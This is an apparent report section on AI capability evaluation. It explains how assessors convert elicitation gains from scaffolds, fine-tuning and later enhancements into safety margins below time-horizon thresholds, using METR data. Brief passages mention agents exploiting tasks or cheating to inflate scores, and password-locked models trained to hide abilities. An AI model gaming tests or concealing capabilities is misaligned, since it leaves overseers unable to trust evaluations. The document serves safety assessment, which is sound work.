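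Assessors should count part of the gains on general coding tests. They can estimate the share that carries over by running the old and new scaffolds on tasks that nobody used in building either, or by asking experts to judge a sample of the work. In Lee and colleagues' text classification experiments, well under half of the new scaffold's lead carried over to new datasets. When extra attempts raise the score on tasks without a checker, assessors should count only the successes that the agent can identify itself.

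Points from exploits, copied solutions, a slow baseline or lucky measurements should not count at all. But the assessor has to fix these faults and repeat the affected tasks, because the model might still succeed at some of them.

These weights also depend on how the developer defines its threshold. If the threshold is a dramatic acceleration of progress, real gains on checkable work deserve full weight, because they speed up research even while people make the decisions. If it is replacing the whole research staff, the same gains deserve less weight, because getting faster at writing kernels does not make a model better at knowing when to abandon a failing idea. A scaffold that made agents explore longer and respond to criticism would matter more for that threshold, even if it did not raise their scores on SWE-bench or KernelBench.

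## How to turn measured gains into the size of a margin

After deciding which gains to count, an assessor must convert them to the same scale as the threshold. METR's 2024 protocol does this using only success rates. Reversing the arithmetic gives the highest score a model can have and still pass.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR sorts its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long, up to 256 hours at the top of level 6. The assessor averages the model's success rates within each level, adds the averages to get *L*, and converts *L* into a horizon in hours:

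H = 4^L / 60

A model that completed every task on levels 0 to 2 and none above would have an *L* of 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes, where level 3 begins. Real models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so for them *H* is the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones. If the decline is symmetric around *H*, then *H* is close to the 50% time horizon that METR later adopted.

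The measured column below is METR's first example. The last column adds a hypothetical later scaffold that raises the success rate by 0.2 on two levels.

| Level | Time for a skilled person | Measured success rate | With the later scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 to 15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15 to 60 minutes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.70 |
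| 4 | 4 to 16 hours | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 and 6 | 16 to 256 hours | 0 | 0 |
| *L* | | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| *H* | | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours |

The scaffold adds 0.4 to *L*, which multiplies the horizon by 4^0.4, or 1.74. In general, a gain of Δ*L* multiplies the horizon by 4^Δ*L*, so half a level doubles it and a whole level quadruples it.

METR did not specify the size of this adjustment. It told assessors to allow for whatever more training or "n months of elicitation" might add, and to base the allowance on the decision being made. A developer about to scale up has to ask whether it could safely hold the larger model's weights, while one about to publish weights has to allow for other people's fine-tuning.

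The formula gives every 0.1 rise in success rate the same weight, so a scaffold that takes month-long tasks from 0% to 10% raises *H* by 15%, as does one that adds ten points on ten-minute tasks. METR accepted that a rise from 0% to 10% ought to count for more than one from 70% to 80%. It kept the simple average because a dangerous agent would have to chain together dozens of routine tasks, which a 10% success rate doesn't allow. For automated research, the first successes on very long tasks may matter more than a simple average allows for, so it's worth looking at the success rate for each task length as well as the total. In one of METR's own examples, an agent has a horizon of only 2.8 hours but succeeds on 20% of month-long tasks, and METR would treat the 2.8-hour figure as misleading.

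### Working back from the threshold

If the threshold is *T* hours and the assessor expects a gain of Δ*L*, the highest score that passes is

T / 4^ΔL

With a threshold of 8 hours and the gain of 0.4 from the table, the limit is 4.6 hours. The top of the confidence interval has to stay below this limit, so if the top is twice the point estimate, the point estimate has to be below 2.3 hours.

The same Δ*L* won't suit every model, because no success rate can exceed 100%. A model that already succeeds on 85% of level 3 tasks can gain at most 15 percentage points there, and most of its later gain would have to come from longer tasks.

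The larger difficulty is setting the threshold, *T*. METR thinks most of the uncertainty in such an assessment is about whether the threshold is right, so a stricter confidence level wouldn't help much. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued only that a horizon of 20 hours is still too low for a tenfold speed-up of AI research. A tenfold speed-up would need close to full automation of the engineering, because checking and correcting a model's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. That argument puts *T* above 20 hours but doesn't establish how far above.

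### Converting points, months and compute

Most measured gains come in percentage points on some benchmark. METR's success curve gives a way to turn them into a change in horizon. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, the curve implies

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

so a scaffold that multiplies the odds of success by *r* at every task length multiplies the horizon *h* by r^(1/β). In METR's 2025 data the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.86.

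METR's work on GPT-4 raised the model's success rate from 30% to 38%, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.43 and the horizon by about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made a much larger gain on MLE-bench, where its medal rate rose from 32.4% in AIDE to 56.0% in MARS. The same formula multiplies its horizon by about 3.1. These factors allow only a rough comparison, because METR fitted its curve to other tasks and winning a Kaggle medal is not the same as finishing a task of known length.

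Months are easier to convert, because METR has measured how fast horizons grow. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170, and the result depends heavily on the starting year.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time to grow by a factor of 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 times | 157 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.6 times | 105 days |
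| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.2 times | 71 days |

A doubling time of four months, which METR and others often use as a round figure, gives 2.8 times.

These trends compare new models with old ones. Most of the growth comes from new training, and METR ran most models in similar scaffolds, so the trends will usually overstate how much an unchanged model gains. They suit forecasts for a whole company, because its next model may be nearly ready. For a single model, they give a cautious estimate, but the actual gains could be larger. On SWE-bench, AISI found that the newest model in a simple scaffold used to score lower than the best agent built on the previous generation.

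Compute is the hardest unit to convert. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 exceeds a fourfold retesting step by a quarter as soon as somebody publishes it. To express that gain in hours, the assessor needs to know how horizons grow with effective compute, and METR has only proposed measuring this. A rough alternative is to convert the gain to time first. In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a fivefold gain is worth about nine months. Over nine months, METR's three trends multiply the horizon by 2.6, 4.1 and 8.1. These estimates differ by a factor of three, which is too imprecise for setting a margin. An assessor who measures a gain in test scores does better to leave compute out of the calculation.

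### How much error to allow for

The 8-point gain METR measured on GPT-4 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't justify a margin of zero. METR gave each score an error of ±6 points. If those errors are independent, the error on the gain is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the data fit a gain of 16 points about as well as they fit no gain.

The percentile to plan for depends on how much worse it would be to clear a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. For this gain, the median is 8 points, the 90th percentile is about 14 and the 97.5th is about 16. A gain of 16 points multiplies the horizon by about 2.2, compared with 1.5 for the median gain.

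Both agents tried the same tasks, so their errors are probably not independent. An assessor who has the individual results can allow for this by bootstrapping the difference between the two scores. METR notes that the errors in different models' horizons are also highly correlated, since they come mostly from the choice of tasks. The ratio of two scaffolds' horizons on the same set of tasks can therefore be much more certain than either horizon.

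The trends have errors too, but the choice of trend matters more. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 over six months. The estimate is 1.9 if the trend starts in 2019 and 4.2 if it starts in 2024.

An assessor can also allow for the same uncertainty twice. METR's January table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Suppose later work multiplies the horizon by 1.5, or by 2.2 at the high end. Multiplying the top of one range by the top of the other gives about 27 hours. But the model is unlikely to be at the top of both at once. If the two errors are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the combined upper end is

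h × g × exp(√(a² + b²))

where *h* is the measured horizon, *g* the expected gain, *a* the logarithm of 729/320 and *b* the logarithm of 2.2/1.5. This comes to about 20 hours. METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max avoided the problem by drawing the starting horizon and the growth rate together.

Measuring a model's current capability better can leave more room below a threshold than refining the estimate of later gains. With METR's older tasks, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 1,268 minutes. Increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 helped cut it to 729 minutes, even though the point estimate rose by 11%. An assessor comparing the top of the interval with a threshold would have gained about nine hours of room. However, METR timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, which weakens the new figure.

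Some error comes from the testing software. When METR moved from its own evaluation system, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences may be due to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and METR suspects its Vivaria scaffold helped them perform slightly better. On the new tasks, the three models METR tested in both systems got nearly identical horizons. A margin below about 1.5 times would be hard to defend unless the assessor had checked for differences between testing systems.

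The upper end also has to lie within the range the test can measure. METR once constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any of its agents had achieved on each task. This composite had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the suspect tasks. The 20-hour bound in the same report was beyond that, so METR could not have checked it with the same tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated. No margin in this section is large enough to cover that variation, so the assessor has to repair the tasks first.

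### A forecast of later enhancements

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how much a single open-sourced or stolen model, itself unchanged, would improve as people kept adding to it. The work came out of Qally's and SaferAI and builds on Davidson and colleagues' survey.

They counted an enhancement if it cost no more than 10% of the original training and made each answer no more than 100 times as expensive. For each one they took the published compute-equivalent gain and marked it down to fit an "average task". A web browsing tool worth perhaps 20 times the compute on question answering became a gain of 8, because it would help much less elsewhere. They then judged how far each enhancement would add to similar ones that already existed. By late 2023, the totals for the five kinds of enhancement were:

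- better data for fine-tuning: 169
- choosing among many answers: 161
- prompting: 45
- scaffolding: 44
- tools: 16

Simply multiplying these would give a gain of several hundred million, which nobody believes. Lifland and colleagues instead sorted the totals from largest to smallest, *C₀* to *C₄*, and gave each a smaller exponent than the last:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

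They set the composability constant *M* at 0.6, which they call arbitrary. At that value, the total gain grew about tenfold a year. They also tried other values. In the table below, the second column applies their formula to the five totals, and the last column converts their growth rates to growth over six months.

| *M* | Total gain by late 2023 | Growth in a year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
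| 0.3 | 1,200 times | 4 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.45 | 5,700 times | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.6 | 46,000 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million times | 40 times | 6.3 times |

Taken at face value, the middle estimate would use up most of a fourfold retesting step in six months with no change to the model, and the highest would exceed it. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They had little to base *M* on, because almost nobody had published results for several enhancements combined. They had expected two of the scaffolds, ReAct and LATS, to overlap heavily, but the two gains multiplied in full on the question-answering test HotpotQA.

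Lifland and colleagues also worry that compute-equivalent gain is very large on any task where more training barely helps, so a large value may reflect weak scaling on that task rather than a powerful enhancement. Spending on enhancements rose over the period, which inflates the trend, but the survey must have missed some enhancements too. They guessed that these errors roughly cancel.

They also expected diminishing returns. No enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the total gain on that task has a ceiling. A straight-line trend of tenfold a year does not account for these diminishing returns. It is also about as fast as the growth in effective compute in Anthropic's illustration. If the trend held, an abandoned model would gain about as much from enhancements as new models gain from training, which is hard to believe for more than a year or so.

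An assessor who applied the old growth rate to a model tested in 2026 would also be adding gains that the measured score already includes. The two largest single gains they counted came from instruction training and from worked examples in the prompt, and developers now train models to follow instructions before release. I would not use the tenfold figure for any decision, but the method would be reasonable to use with better data. Lifland and colleagues largely agreed, and recommended experiments that hold the model fixed, try enhancements in combination, and track raw scores on the tasks that matter.

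If an assessor checks each projection later, as METR recommends, its own records would be a good place to start. If the next model resembles the past ones, the largest gain among *n* earlier models will be at least as large as the next gain with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 80% with four records and 95% with 19. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The assessor can then see how much of the hidden ability the elicitation recovers. This test measures only the elicitation gap, because it can't include methods that don't exist yet.

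### Counting each gain once

The safest way to combine several gains is to measure them in order, each with the earlier ones already in place. Suppose a new scaffold takes a model's horizon from 4 hours to 6, and fine-tuning in that scaffold takes it to 7.5. The factors are 1.5 and 1.25, and their product, 1.875, is the total measured gain. If a different team had fine-tuned the model in the old scaffold and found a factor of 1.5, multiplying the two separate results would give 2.25, counting some of the improvement twice.

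If the assessor has already counted refusals and unchecked answers as successes, the margin should not also include past gains from fixing refusals and adding a checking step. Similarly, the score of a scaffold that draws eight answers and picks the best already includes a gain from extra attempts, so a separate allowance for more attempts should cover only those beyond the eighth.

Assessors can also make mistakes by mixing units, such as months and multiples of scale. METR's time trends already include gains from larger training runs, better algorithms and better post-training. If a developer would complete a fourfold scale-up within six months, an assessor who adds six months of the trend to a margin for that scale-up counts it twice.

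Some thresholds already include an allowance for later gains. In 2024, METR proposed, as a very conservative starting point, that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold scale-up. Today's leading models are far above one hour, so the threshold is no longer of practical use, but subtracting another margin for scale-up from it would have counted the scale-up twice. METR's later reports rely on a similar allowance but don't quantify it. They treat benchmark horizons as rough upper bounds on ability in real work, because agents do worse in messier settings. An assessor who has already lowered a score to account for unusable work can't count that allowance again.

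### How the interval and access to weights change the margin

The remaining inputs are time and people. Let *E* be the factor by which the people who matter could raise the horizon now, with known methods, and let *D* be the time in which new methods double the horizon of an unchanged model. If the margin has to last for a time *t*, it is

M = E × 2^(t/D)

and the top of the measured interval must be below *T*/*M*. The time *t* includes the reassessment interval and however long the developer needs to respond to a bad result.

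Nobody has measured *D*, so suppose for illustration that it is nine months, which is about half the pace of METR's trend since 2023. Suppose also that safeguards take two months to put in place and that the threshold is 40 hours, a working week. For people who can only use the model through the developer's service, take *E* as 1.5, the middle of METR's result for GPT-4. For people who can fine-tune the model freely, take *E* as 2.2, the upper end of that result, because METR had only limited access to fine-tuning.

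| Who works on the model | Time to cover | *M* | Highest horizon that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside users, retest every three months | 5 months | 2.2 | 18 hours |
| Outside users, retest every six months | 8 months | 2.8 | 14 hours |
| Developer's own staff, retest every six months | 8 months | 4.1 | 10 hours |
| Anyone, after the weights become public | 24 months | 14 | 3 hours |

Halving the interval between tests gains four hours for outside users. This helps only if the more frequent tests are as thorough, because a rushed test can lose more than four hours through poor elicitation. Redwood Research suggests making retests comparable by applying elicitation each time to a fixed deployment that is somewhat more permissive than the real one.

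For automated research, the third row is the relevant one at most developers, because their own staff would be using the model.

The two years in the last row is an arbitrary cutoff, because published weights remain usable indefinitely. The danger from the old model fades once a better one is freely available, and returns on work with it should diminish. But under these assumptions, the developer could publish the weights of a model near today's frontier on the basis of a test score only if *D* were well over nine months or the threshold were much higher. If the weights are stored securely, the period the margin must cover restarts at every test. If they are stolen, the margin needed rises from the value in the third row to the value in the fourth.

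A margin can also be measured in the speed of research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* regards a threefold acceleration of AI progress as potentially extremely dangerous and recommends pausing at twofold unless protective measures are ready, which leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5. The essay notes that at a threefold acceleration, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning would also improve three times as fast. In the formula above, *D* would fall from nine months to three, and new methods would multiply the horizon fourfold in six months instead of 1.6-fold. A developer whose models have started to speed up its research would therefore need a larger margin or a shorter interval, even if every earlier model had stayed within the old margin.
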